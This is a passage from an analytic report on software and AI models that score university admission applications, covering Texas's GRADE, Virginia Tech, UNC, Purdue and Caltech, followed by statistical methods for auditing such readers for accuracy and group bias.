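GRADE's largest errors also seem to have been on the applications that got the least attention. Where its scores differed from readers' scores, they tended to be lower, and the biggest differences were on applications that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 but readers scored between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that these applicants had publications or other strengths that the model couldn't detect. Many of these applicants would have been rejected anyway, but errors this large are a good reason to read more of their files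 in full.

### The critics and the makers

GRADE attracted little attention until late 2020, when its developers gave a talk for the physics department at the University of Maryland. Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, had criticised the system on Twitter the day before. According to Inside Higher Ed, the critics' main objections were that GRADE favoured elite universities, reduced letters to word counts, ignored personal statements and could disadvantage women and minorities.

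The objection about elite universities is well supported. Besides the historical admission rates, GRADE used lists of "elite" and "good" universities based on a survey of Texas faculty. Students with very high grades from elite universities got an extra boost. Critics feared that this would hurt applicants from women's colleges and historically Black universities. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that there had apparently been no audit of how scores differed between demographic groups. However, readers were instructed to look out for unusual home institutions when they checked a file.

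The letter scores partly reflected the department's preference for research potential over technical skill. That preference could be reasonable and still be unfair to a student whose college offers no research, because the professors there can write only about classes. The critics also argued that letters describe women differently from men. The evidence is mixed, and without scores by sex, no one can know whether any difference affected GRADE.

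Musthafa said that GRADE completely threw out the parts of an application that give marginalised students a voice. That wasn't true of the letters, which influenced the score, but it was true of the statement of purpose. Waters and Miikkulainen tried including statements and found that they didn't improve predictions, perhaps because the committee had never given them much weight or because word counts missed what readers noticed. Readers could still use the statement in a full review, but they weren't told to look for it in a quick check. An applicant with a low score and an excellent statement could therefore be rejected without anyone reading the statement.

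The developers' main reply was that GRADE gave no weight to race or sex. In a separate experiment, they had added gender, ethnicity and national origin as features, and all three got a weight of zero. Miikkulainen told The Register that this meant reviewers had not used these attributes in their decisions (*Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI*, 2020).

That is too strong a conclusion. With GRADE's training method, a yes-or-no feature such as being a woman keeps a weight of zero as long as

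|number of women admitted − number the model predicts without the feature| ≤ λ

Suppose 100 women applied and the committee admitted 10, although the rest of their applications implied that 16 would get in. If λ were 6 or more, the weight would still be zero. Waters and Miikkulainen don't report λ, so it is hard to say how large a bias the experiment could have missed.

Proxies could hide an even larger penalty, because applicants' sex adds less to the predictions of a model that already marks down women's colleges. National origin is an especially weak test, because the university an applicant attended usually reveals the country, and GRADE also had their residency status. The zero weights make a large, direct penalty like the one at St George's less likely, but they don't show that the committee's decisions were fair.

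The other reply was that a person looked at every application. Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, objected that a reader who has seen a low score will inevitably be influenced by it. GRADE's procedure made this more likely, because agreeing with the score took about four minutes and disagreeing took 20. But readers didn't accept every score. Of the 440 applications marked for a quick check, 362 got only that, so about 78 seem to have had a full review, though some of these may have been close calls that the committee wanted to read again.

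Rolston also told The Register that machine-learning systems give little guidance on how they reach their results. This is a fair criticism of many systems, but less so of GRADE, which listed each applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes for the reader. Anyone in the department could also have examined its 58 weights. But as at St George's, being able to inspect the rule was of limited use if nobody compared its effects on different groups.

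### Why Texas stopped

The university gave two reasons for dropping GRADE. On 1 December 2020, while the developers were giving their talk, the computer science department tweeted that it had phased out the system because it knew such software could encode bias. A few days later, a spokesperson said changes in the data and software had made GRADE too difficult to maintain. According to the full statement, published by Texas Standard, the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020.

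If so, the public criticism can't have been the cause, because it only began in late November. The department may have worried about bias earlier, but maintenance is the only reason given in the formal explanation. That reason is believable because a graduate student had built the system and the developers expected another student to maintain it part-time.

It is also unclear how much GRADE changed over those seven years. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the training data to grow each year, but Rolston understood that the department had kept using the 2013 model. If so, the model would not have reflected later changes in what the faculty wanted. Retraining it would have meant using some decisions that GRADE's earlier scores had influenced, which could have reinforced an early mistake about a particular university.

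The university declined to tell The Register whether it had informed applicants that software was scoring them. Miikkulainen said there were no plans to replace GRADE with another algorithm, although the department was by then receiving more than 1,200 applications a year, about twice as many as in 2013.

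## AI readers in use in 2025 and 2026

St George's and Texas used software to predict decisions on whole applications. The universities that use AI readers today mostly use them just to score essays, and stress that people still decide whom to admit. Public information about these systems comes largely from the universities' own statements and from journalists. None of the universities in this section seems to have published figures on how reliable its system is or how it scores different groups of applicants.

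### How common they are

In the College Board's survey of American colleges, 1% of respondents reported automated scoring. That is about three colleges, because only 262 to 277 answered the questions on AI. Bloem and colleagues also report that 3% used AI for qualitative analysis of written materials and 5% used it to sort and process applications. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the 2,800 colleges asked, the true number with automated scoring could be anywhere from about 6 to 90. They weren't a random sample, and colleges that don't want to discuss their software may have been less likely to respond. The questions covered the 2024–25 season, so the figures leave out Virginia Tech, which started using an AI reader a season later.

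Claims that many colleges use "AI in admissions" may refer mostly to tasks other than reading applications. In the same survey, 33% of colleges had AI chatbots and 18% used AI in recruitment.

The University of Michigan had more than 105,000 applicants in 2023–24, but an admissions counsellor there confirmed that the office doesn't use AI to review applications, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025).

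### Virginia Tech replaces one of two readers

Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025. Each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For the season that opened in August 2025, the university replaced one of the two people with an AI model. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, a second person now reads an essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

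The university's model is a large language model that its researchers trained on past essays and the scoring rubric, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025). Louis Hickman, a psychologist who co-wrote the study of personal qualities by Lira and colleagues, leads the research team. The university hasn't said whether the team also trained the model on past readers' scores, which would make it a rating-trained model.

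Virginia Tech says that it spent three years creating and testing the approach and that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness. It gave no results from those tests. It also promised to monitor the system closely and "continue to evaluate outcomes". It received 58,052 applications in the first season, but its list of admissions news still included no evaluation of the AI reader in October 2026. Nobody outside the university can check the claims about accuracy and fairness, though they may well be true.

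### How much reading the model saves

Juan Espinoza, Virginia Tech's head of enrolment, told Gecker that the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour and would save at least 8,000 hours. The university's 200 essay readers take an average of two minutes per essay. If all 57,622 applicants sent four essays, reading each essay once would take about 7,700 hours, so the estimated saving is roughly the time that one full set of human readings used to take.

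The estimated time saving doesn't seem to allow for essays on which the person and the model disagree. For every 10% of essays that go to a second person, the saving falls by about 770 hours. Under the stricter limit on disagreement, essays will need a second person more often than they used to need a third reading, unless the model agrees with people much better than they agree with one another.

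Virginia Tech could have saved about as much time by asking for two essays instead of four and keeping two human readers. The University of Georgia cut its reading that way when it dropped its second essay, partly to make life a little better for its reviewers, according to its *Changes for the 2027 freshman application*. Common App's *Virginia Tech* page still lists four required personal statements. Virginia Tech may learn more from four essays than from two, but it would need to compare decisions made with each number to know whether the extra essays justify using an AI reader.

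### What the two-point limit catches

The limit is good at catching large errors on single essays. If a tired reader gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 9, and the model gives it an 8, a second person will read it. Under the old rule, a 4 and an 8 from two readers wouldn't have been far enough apart to trigger another reading.

It is much worse at catching a small error that affects a whole group. If the model scores applicants from one group a point too low, that difference is within the limit and doesn't trigger a second reading unless the person and the model also disagree for other reasons.

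An example shows how this would change who gets a second reading. It assumes that the person and the model both give whole-number scores, that their random errors are independent and equally large, and that the difference between their scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. Virginia Tech hasn't published the real spread, so the example's percentages are only illustrative.

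| Result for an essay | Model scores the group fairly | Model scores the group one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human score at least three points higher | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Human score at least three points lower | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Essay goes to a second person | 21.1% | 26.7% |

The total number of second readings rises only modestly, but they go to different essays. In the affected group, applicants whose first reader was generous become more than twice as likely to get a second reading, which will probably lower their score, while those whose first reader was too harsh become less than half as likely to get one. The model therefore disadvantages the group even if its scores never count.

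The university could detect this by recording whether the human or the model gave the higher score when they disagreed. In the example, the human score is higher in 85% of the affected group's second readings, compared with half for everyone else. If the readers share the model's bias, however, their scores will agree with the model's as often as for any other group, and the pattern will disappear.

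### Whether the AI score counts

How much the affected group loses depends on how the university combines the scores into a final one. Virginia Tech describes the model as "designed to confirm, not replace" the human score, which suggests that the university uses the human score rather than averaging the two. In WSLS's *VT to incorporate AI in its admissions process* (2025), a spokesperson says that grading and scoring decisions are "by people and people alone". But the university hasn't explicitly ruled out averaging, or explained how it combines the two human scores when a second person reads an essay.

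The table continues the example of a model that scores one group a point too low. In the first row, the university drops the AI score and averages the two human scores whenever the limit triggers a second reading.

| How the university gets the final score | Average loss per essay for the affected group |
|---|---|
| Averages the human and AI scores if they are within two points | 0.26 points |
| Uses the human score, and averages in any second human score | 0.11 points |
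| Uses the human score, but any second human score replaces it | 0.21 points |

With averaging, essays within the limit lose half a point. The loss across all essays is smaller because the AI score doesn't count for the others, which often had a generous first reader. If the model only confirms the first reader's score, it doesn't lower any score directly, but it changes which essays get a second reading, and this still lowers the group's scores by between a tenth and a fifth of a point. Confirming therefore does less harm than averaging, but the advantage nearly disappears if the second human reader's score replaces the first.

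These losses would matter only to applicants near a cut-off. Virginia Tech admitted 37,149 of its 58,052 applicants, or 64%, according to College Board's *Virginia Polytechnic Institute and State University* page. The university also considers grades, courses and the intended major. If the lost points lowered a group's overall standing by a twentieth of a standard deviation, about 19 in every 1,000 of its applicants would lose a place, or more than 100 people in a group of 6,000.

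### One reading instead of two

Using AI only to confirm a human score is less reliable than averaging two human scores, because most final scores then depend on a single human reading. In the example, the random error variance is 2.0 for one person's scores and 1.0 for the average of two people's scores. With the AI check, and a second human score averaged in whenever the limit triggers one, the variance is about 1.45. If the university used to average two readers' scores, the AI check therefore provides a little over half of the improvement that the second reader did. It would provide less if the model and the readers tend to make the same mistakes.

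Virginia Tech says it lowered the limit "to ensure the highest levels of accuracy". The stricter limit catches more disagreements, but it doesn't by itself make the new process more accurate than the old one, which gave every essay two human readings before anyone applied the limit.

The share of essays on which the model and the person agree within two points would also be a weak measure of the model. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of two points, a program that gave every essay the average score would be within two points of the person about 79% of the time. Language models often bunch their scores in the middle of the scale, so the university would need to publish the spread of the AI scores along with the agreement rate.

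It is also unclear whether readers see the AI score before they give their own. If they do, they may adjust their scores towards it, or stay within two points of it to avoid triggering another reading. Either would raise the agreement rate, because the human score would no longer be an independent check on the AI.

### What the software at Chapel Hill scores

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used an AI reader for much longer, though few applicants knew. Its admissions office has used Project Essay Grade (PEG), an automated scoring engine from Measurement Incorporated, since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). PEG, which also scored the schoolchildren's essays in Huang and Wilson's comparison with language models, gives each UNC essay a score from 1 to 4.

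The university says it chose the company because the software could assess mechanics, complexity and grammar without evaluating content. Its 2022–23 guidelines for readers listed word choice, sentence structure and variety, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length among the things the score reflects, according to The Daily Tar Heel, which had a copy.

UNC's model was trained on human ratings. The company first rescored old UNC essays in a 2018 pilot, and the university used scores from its strongest evaluators to train the engine. After a second pilot in 2019, UNC approved the version still in use in early 2025. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) cites the company's explanation that the engine matches features of the text with the scores people gave to essays with similar features, rather than reading an essay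 as a person would.

An essay score that ignores content still isn't neutral, because stylistic features correlated with both SAT scores and family income in the University of California essays. A score for mechanics might therefore vary more with an applicant's background than a score for leadership would. UNC sends the essays to the company without names, but the text still contains these stylistic proxies for background.

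The model also dates from 2019, before ChatGPT. If UNC's readers now distrust very polished prose and the model still scores it highly, its scores may differ from theirs more than they did in the pilots.

### How much the score matters at UNC

UNC says its evaluators read every essay and use the software's score as an extra check on their own. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, told The Daily Tar Heel that readers can override the score, that the office doesn't use it to cut applicants in a first round, and that she didn't think a decision would ever depend on that score alone. She also said the software was generally more consistent than people. That is probably true, but consistency doesn't show that the software measures writing well.

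Internal slides suggest that the score can still matter for borderline applicants. In January 2023 the office had to change provisional decisions to meet its targets, moving 700 North Carolina residents from admission to the waiting list or rejection, another 450 from the waiting list to rejection, and 175 global applicants in the other direction. In the slides, the office told readers to consider the automated essay scores, along with activities and personal qualities, when choosing whom to move, according to The Daily Tar Heel.

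This is compatible with Feldman's account, since the score was one of several things readers had to consider. But a factor that matters little in most files can decide the outcome when a reader is choosing between very similar applicants. A staff member told one former student that the essay score wasn't that important to a final decision. That may be true for the average applicant but quite misleading for the 1,325 people whose decisions the office had to change.

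After the newspaper's reports drew criticism, UNC updated its admissions website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about the Common App essay and school transcripts. UNC has dropped its own short-answer questions for 2026–27, according to College Transitions' *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays*. The Common App essay, which the software scores, is now the only essay UNC asks for, so readers have less of an applicant's other writing to check a surprising score against.

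### Purdue's summer research programme

The most detailed account of a system in use comes from Purdue University's Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship, which received about 3,000 applications for 2026. Fixed rules, including a minimum grade average of 3.2 and a statement of at least 450 words, removed about 1,800 of them. Aggarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 score the statements of purpose from the remaining 1,200 or so.

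The model scored each statement out of 18, with up to three points for each of six measures of passion, clarity of purpose and resilience. It had to explain each score with a strength, a weakness and short quotations from the statement. The run took 4.6 hours overnight and cost $25, or about two cents per statement. UNC's maximum budget for PEG in 2024–25 was $53,000, or about 73 cents per application if UNC received as many as the year before. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a small programme from using a general language model.

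The team set the model's strictness using about nine statements that the coordinator had scored, about three at each of three levels. They adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. This is a sensible way to set up a prompt, but matching about nine statements after repeated adjustments doesn't show how well the model would score the other 1,200.

### A rubric rewritten for the model

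Purdue's old rubric included criteria such as "contagious enthusiasm", which the model applied poorly. The team replaced them with criteria a reader can verify in the text, such as whether the applicant mentions both an interest in science and a motivation to continue. The model then scored more consistently, and the coordinator could check its work more easily.

But under the old rubric, a student at a small college could earn full marks for initiative with a self-driven project supervised by a local professor. The new wording gives full marks only for seeking opportunities outside the student's own institution. That may be harder for a student who has to work every summer or look after a relative, however much initiative they show at home.

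Full marks for reflection now also require a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues", whereas the old rubric accepted any exceptionally difficult situation on which the applicant had reflected. It isn't obvious whether years of caring for a sick parent would qualify, and the model has to decide this for every applicant. Human readers would face the same problem because the rubric's wording is unclear, but a model may apply one interpretation to the whole pool without anybody noticing.

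### Four hours for 1,200 statements

One coordinator reviewed the model's output and chose the shortlist in about four hours, work that had previously taken a team of graders several weeks. Aggarwal and colleagues call this human review essential and stress that the model didn't select anyone. But with 1,200 applicants, the coordinator spent an average of about 12 seconds on each, while most people need two to eight minutes to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words.

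The coordinator saved time by scanning the quotations the model had chosen instead of rereading the whole statement. This can reveal a score with no support in the text. It is much less likely to reveal a passage the model missed, because that passage won't be among the quotations. The check is therefore better at catching applicants the model overrated than those it underrated.

The coordinator also read the applications in order of their total score, which may have strengthened the model's influence. Someone who reaches the 900th statement knows that the model ranked 899 others higher and has probably already flagged many strong candidates, so even an excellent statement may look ordinary by then. GRADE's readers at Texas had a similar problem when they saw its score before their quick check. Hiding the scores and randomizing the order would avoid this, but would also lose much of the time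 saved.

The study compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more, but four points or more for those it scored below 10. A statement with a 9 from one model could therefore get a 13 from another, which would move it far up the coordinator's list.

The spread shows that the choice of model matters most for applicants near the bottom of the list, who probably also got the least human attention. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2's own scores are unstable, since some of the disagreement comes from models that Purdue rejected. The team had found GPT-5-mini inadequate for the task and GPT-4o too lenient or inconsistent with weak statements.

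Purdue hasn't formally tested the system's reliability or fairness, and the team compared the model with people only informally. The final selection also used other criteria, so nobody can tell how much the scores changed who got a place. Aggarwal and colleagues plan a proper comparison with a panel of human readers and call a fairness audit important future work. They are unusually open about these limits, and they published the full rubric and prompt. This lets outsiders find problems like the ones above, but also lets future applicants see exactly which phrases earn points.

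### Caltech's video interviews

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to check whether applicants understand research they present as their own. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video. Caltech's faculty review the recording and apparently judge the answers themselves. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, told Gecker that the tool tests whether a student can "claim this research intellectually".

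A student's explanation of their project is better evidence of authorship than an AI-text detector can provide. A student who did the work should be able to explain why an experiment failed or what they would change, while one who bought the project from a consultant may struggle. However, a well-coached student can learn to explain a project that somebody else designed.

Pallie also said that the interview shows whether there is "a level of joy" around the project. Joy is much harder to judge fairly than understanding of a method. Students who are shy, autistic or speaking a second language may show less enthusiasm on camera than they feel, and ordinary interviewers agree poorly with one another even when they can ask their own questions. Caltech would do better to have its faculty score understanding and enthusiasm separately.

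### Summaries without scores

Some universities use AI to prepare an application for a human reader without scoring it. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript, and a person then reads the essay and reviews the whole file, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. Stony Brook University in New York is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters. UNC's readers see its essay scores in the admissions software Slate, which offers a similar feature called Reader AI. UNC wouldn't say whether it uses Slate to review essays.

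AI summaries could help readers notice context that would change how they see a transcript. Richard Beatty, a senior enrolment official at Stony Brook, gave Gecker the example of a student who was ill in the second year of high school or whose parent had died. A tired reader could easily miss one sentence about this in a counsellor's letter.

A model summarizing the letter can also miss the parent's death, and that omission would be harder to find than a wrong score. Virginia Tech's rule works by comparing two numbers, which isn't possible with a summary. If the summary leaves out the death, a reader who relies on it sees only a year of poor grades and has no reason to open the letter.

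## How to audit an AI reader

Most universities already have the old applications, trained readers and students' later records needed to audit an AI reader. The table lists the steps and the main failure each can detect.

| Step | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Write down what the score should measure | A consistent score for the wrong quality |
| Have two people score fresh files without seeing the model's score | Agreement that comes from readers copying the model |
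| Compare human–human with human–model agreement | A model that is a poor substitute for a second reader |
| Compare groups at equal human scores | A penalty that the readers don't apply |
| Compare groups' later results at equal model scores | A penalty that the readers share |
| Change names, schools or wording and score the file again | Reliance on details that shouldn't count |
| Repeat runs, and retest after each model change | Luck, and shifts in harshness |
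| Have people fully read a random sample of low-scored files | Good applicants whom nobody would otherwise notice |

### Start with a definition

The definition should cover both the quality a score measures and the things that shouldn't affect it. For a leadership score, it would specify whether running a household for a sick parent counts and whether clumsy grammar matters. Otherwise, when auditors find that the model marks down informal writing, they can't tell whether that is an error.

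This step is necessary even when the AI's scores closely match human scores. *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, explains that scoring engines typically learn to reproduce past scores instead of applying the rubric. If past readers gave long essays high marks for leadership, the engine can learn to base its leadership score partly on length.

A prompted model receives the rubric, but nobody can list the features behind its scores. It therefore needs more testing than an older scoring engine whose features people can inspect.

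### Fresh files and blind readers

The office should draw the audit files at random from the whole pool, with extra files from small groups. The files must be new to the model, so the office should exclude any it used to adjust the prompt. The two readers should work separately, and neither should know the model's score.

School testing programmes do something similar every year. *The Quest for Consistency*, from Measurement Incorporated, the company behind UNC's software, reports that 10–20% of responses to American state tests are usually scored twice. In their 2018 guide for the College Board, *Understanding Holistic Review in Higher Education Admissions*, Coleman and Keith recommend several readers per application and note that later readers sometimes don't see earlier reviews. They also advise colleges to check how lenient or severe each reader is, especially where only one person reads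 a file. An AI reader that scores the whole pool needs that check even more.

### How much agreement is enough

ETS, the testing organisation that runs the GRE, has published much of the research on this question. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) covers human and automated scoring together, which is sensible because errors in the human scores also affect any test of the software.

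*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes three common thresholds. The model's weighted kappa or correlation with a human reader should be at least 0.70. Its weighted kappa with a human reader should be less than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two human readers. Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human readers' average.

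These thresholds don't transfer well to admissions. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.32, as they did for the Dutch personal statements, even a perfect model would correlate with one reader at only 0.57 and fail the first threshold. The second threshold is too easy to meet. A model that correlated with a reader at 0.23 would pass, because that is only 0.09 below the correlation between the two readers, but it would capture only a sixth of the variation in what the readers agree on.

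ETS researchers have proposed a measure that allows for noisy readers, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the model with the "true score", the average that an essay would get from a very large panel of readers:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than giving everyone the average. Nobody observes true scores, but two independent human scores on a sample of files are enough to estimate the result. If the model's scores have the best possible average and spread, the formula becomes

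PRMSE = (human–model correlation)² / human–human correlation

If a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with a reader's, and two readers' scores also correlate at 0.5, the model therefore has a PRMSE of 0.5, meaning that it predicts half of the variation in the average score a large panel would give.

An AI reader can do well on one measure and badly on another. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which an engine had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost the same average score as the human readers, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. There is no accepted minimum for PRMSE, so a university should choose one before it sees its results.

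### A penalty that overall agreement hides

Suppose that human readers' scores for applicants with and without fee waivers follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. If an applicant needs a 10 to pass, 15.9% of each group pass. If a model then scores fee-waiver applicants half a point too low, only 10.6% of them pass, which is 0.67 times the rate of the other group. Among 2,000 fee-waiver applicants, about 211 would pass instead of 317.

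The penalty barely changes overall agreement. For example, it would lower a weighted kappa of 0.72 between the model and a reader to 0.71. The model's average score for the whole pool is 0.25 points, or 0.125 standard deviations, below the readers' average. If two readers have a kappa of 0.75 with each other, the biased model meets all three of the usual thresholds.

The audit therefore has to compare the model's errors between groups. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model on American school essays and tested it on 2,000 others. The model gave every racial group higher scores than human graders did, by between 0.146 standard deviations for white students and 0.178 for those in the "others" category. If an audit allowed each group a gap of up to 0.15, the model would pass for white and Black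 students and fail for Asian, Hispanic and other students, even though these gaps differ by at most about 0.03. That difference could easily be chance, since the test included only 98 Asian students.

### Equal human scores and later results

Comparing applicants whom people scored equally can reveal a penalty that the software added, once the auditors allow for the noise in human scores that complicated the school-essay results. If one group's true average is lower by Δ and the human scores have a reliability of *r*, even a perfect model will seem to mark that group down by

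apparent penalty = (1 − *r*) × Δ

If the gap is 0.4 standard deviations and the average of two readers' scores has a reliability of 0.67, the apparent penalty is 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than many of the biases auditors look for. Because two people scored each file, the auditors can estimate the reliability and subtract this penalty.

An audit that compares applicants with equal human scores will miss any bias the readers share with the model. Later results can help detect it, because members of an underrated group should do better at university than other students with the same model score. If fee-waiver students who scored 9 from the model have an average grade of 3.4, and other students who scored 9 average 3.2, the model probably underrates fee-waiver students. A university should look at grades and graduation separately, because a student who has to work long hours may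 get lower grades for reasons unrelated to the application. The university will lack results for the applicants it rejected, unless it can use a national database.

### Changing a detail in real files

Auditors can change a name or a school in real files from past years. These files contain odd details that the invented profiles in earlier experiments lacked. Auditors should also rewrite some essays in plainer or less fluent English and have people check that the content has not changed.

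This test is cheap because each file serves as its own comparison. If the scores of the two versions correlate at 0.9, about 160 files are enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing the average scores of two different groups takes far more:

files per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the gap in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the audit would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five. A gap of 0.1 requires about 1,570 files per group. The half-point penalty in the example is a gap of 0.25, which requires about 250 per group.

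Two people reading one short essay from each of 3,140 applicants would need about 210 hours in total, at two minutes an essay. Virginia Tech expects its model to save at least 8,000 hours, so a large university could find the time to do this every year. But if a group has only 200 applicants, an audit is unlikely to detect a gap much below 0.2 standard deviations, however many other files it includes. The university could combine several years of files, as long as the model and the rubric stayed the same.

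### New models and low scores

Running the model several times on the same files shows how much its scores vary by chance. Running a new version on a fixed set of files with human scores can show whether it is harsher than the old one, either overall or on one group. Aggarwal and colleagues at Purdue found that they had to review their set of example statements again whenever the underlying model changed.

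The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Principles for Responsible AI in Medical School and Residency Selection* (2025) advises against changing the process during an admissions cycle. If a supplier withdraws a model mid-cycle, the office can follow the spirit of that advice by rescoring the whole pool with the replacement. At Purdue's price of about two cents each, rescoring 50,000 statements would cost about $1,000.

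Low-scored files need their own check because they usually get the least attention. Suppose a model gives 2,000 applicants low scores, and people read a random 300 of those files in full. If they find six applicants who should have gone forward, there are probably about 40 among the 2,000, though anything from 15 to 85 is plausible. Even if they find none, there could still be about 20. The office should mix the sampled files with others so that readers don't know which ones the model scored low.

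### The four-fifths benchmark

Auditors often summarise a difference in pass rates with the four-fifths rule, which comes from American hiring guidelines first published in 1978. In the version published by the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of "adverse impact". The ratio of 0.67 in the worked example is below this threshold.

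A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If three of 20 applicants pass in one group and five of 20 in another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.6, but the difference is only two applicants.

The ratio also depends on how selective the university is. The table shows the ratio that the same bias produces at three cut-offs, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the groups are otherwise equal.

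| Pass rate of the other group | Model scores one group 0.1 standard deviations low | Model scores one group 0.25 standard deviations low |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 15.9% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.58 |

A university that passes half its applicants could use the model with the larger bias and still narrowly meet the benchmark. So a ratio above 0.8 isn't evidence that a model is fair, and a university should also report the gap in scores.

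Under the hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies usually don't expect an employer to examine each part of a selection process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. An audit of an AI reader should examine the model's scores anyway, because generous decisions later in the process can hide a penalty against a group in the essay scores until the process changes.

The EEOC may soon withdraw its guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies free to keep using the guidelines. Universities can still calculate the ratio, which was only a rule of thumb for them.

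### Whether people correct the model

Most universities with AI readers rely on human review as their main safeguard. Human review works only if people notice the model's errors and are willing to overrule it, and research outside admissions has found that people sometimes trust software too much and sometimes too little.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants predicted how well business students would do from their application data. Those who had watched a statistical model make predictions, some of them bad, became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. A human reader who has caught one absurd essay score from an AI might similarly start to ignore its good ones.

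*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether people catch software errors, using a technical fault that gave staff at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. But they also had information from the call, whereas an admissions reader who sees only a score and a few quotations has little other information to check the score against.

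There is less evidence from admissions. Readers at Texas didn't accept all of GRADE's scores, but nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with GRADE if they hadn't seen its scores first.

A university can measure this deference with old files. It can randomly assign readers to see a model score of either 8 or 10 for the same essays. If the first group's own scores average 8.2 and the second group's 9.0, the two-point difference in the model's score has shifted the readers' scores by 0.8 points, a weight of 40%. If the model then scored essays half a point too low, the readers' scores would fall by about 0.2 points, even if the university counts only the human scores.

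The simplest remedy is to have human readers enter their own scores before they see the model's. This saves less time than having them quickly check the model's scores, but it gives the office independent judgements to compare with the model's.

### Rubrics, quotations and masking

Rubrics that describe observable behaviour seem to make scores more consistent, as they did at Ottawa and Purdue, but not necessarily more valid. The Dutch rubric improved agreement without improving prediction.

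Aggarwal and colleagues required the model to quote the applicant's statement for every score, and they consider this their most valuable design choice for human review. But even a quotation that supports a score may not be the reason the model gave it. To find what the quotations leave out, someone has to read a sample of the statements before seeing the model's output.

Removing names and schools protects applicants' privacy and stops the model from reacting to those details, but the remaining text still contains clues to who the applicant is. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that automated tools have trouble removing a description of an unusual research project or a mentor's name. Badola and colleagues trained a small model to guess a writer's racial group from school essays on set topics such as driverless cars. It was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing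 "white". This is a weak signal, but application essays usually say much more about the writer.

Masking can also remove useful context, and auditors need the masked details to compare groups. It is probably best to hide these details from the model and store them separately for the audit.

Berkeley's pilot had mixed results, so it's unclear whether leaving out letters would make scores fairer. A university could test this by scoring past applications with and without letters, then comparing how well each set of scores predicts later results and how large the gaps between groups are.

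### Disclosure, appeals and professional guidance

Student Defense (2026), an American legal advocacy group, wants colleges to tell prospective applicants how they use AI. AAMC suggests that schools state on their websites at which stage they use AI and what people do. Disclosure lets applicants and journalists ask for evidence, though it doesn't correct any scores. Much of what outsiders know about UNC's system comes from documents that a student newspaper obtained six years after the university started using it.

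Appeals are a weaker safeguard than checking a random sample of low-scored files, because applicants rarely see their scores and so can't tell whether one is wrong. Applicants with private counsellors would probably also appeal more often. A random sample can find mistakes without waiting for a complaint, but a university should still correct any error an applicant identifies.

AAMC gives the most specific advice of the admissions bodies. It recommends a pilot with little or nothing at stake, a yearly bias audit and a written record of how the school built the system. It also recommends a diverse oversight committee that includes AI experts and community members, and it treats AI as support for human decisions. AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Resources for Admission and Selection Processes* adds tools for judging whether a school is ready and for comparing vendors. But AAMC's principles don't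 specify how large a gap is acceptable or how many files an audit needs, so a school could follow all of them and still run a test too small to find a serious bias.

NACAC, the main American association of admissions officers and school counsellors, says much less. In its *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* (2025), it includes one short passage on AI, asking that its use reflect values such as transparency and fairness. The guide has been purely advisory since 2020, after the Justice Department objected that parts of the earlier, binding code restricted competition. A NACAC committee has called for clear guidelines on how colleges should tell applicants about AI in the review process, but the 2025 guide doesn't provide them.

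### When fairness aims conflict

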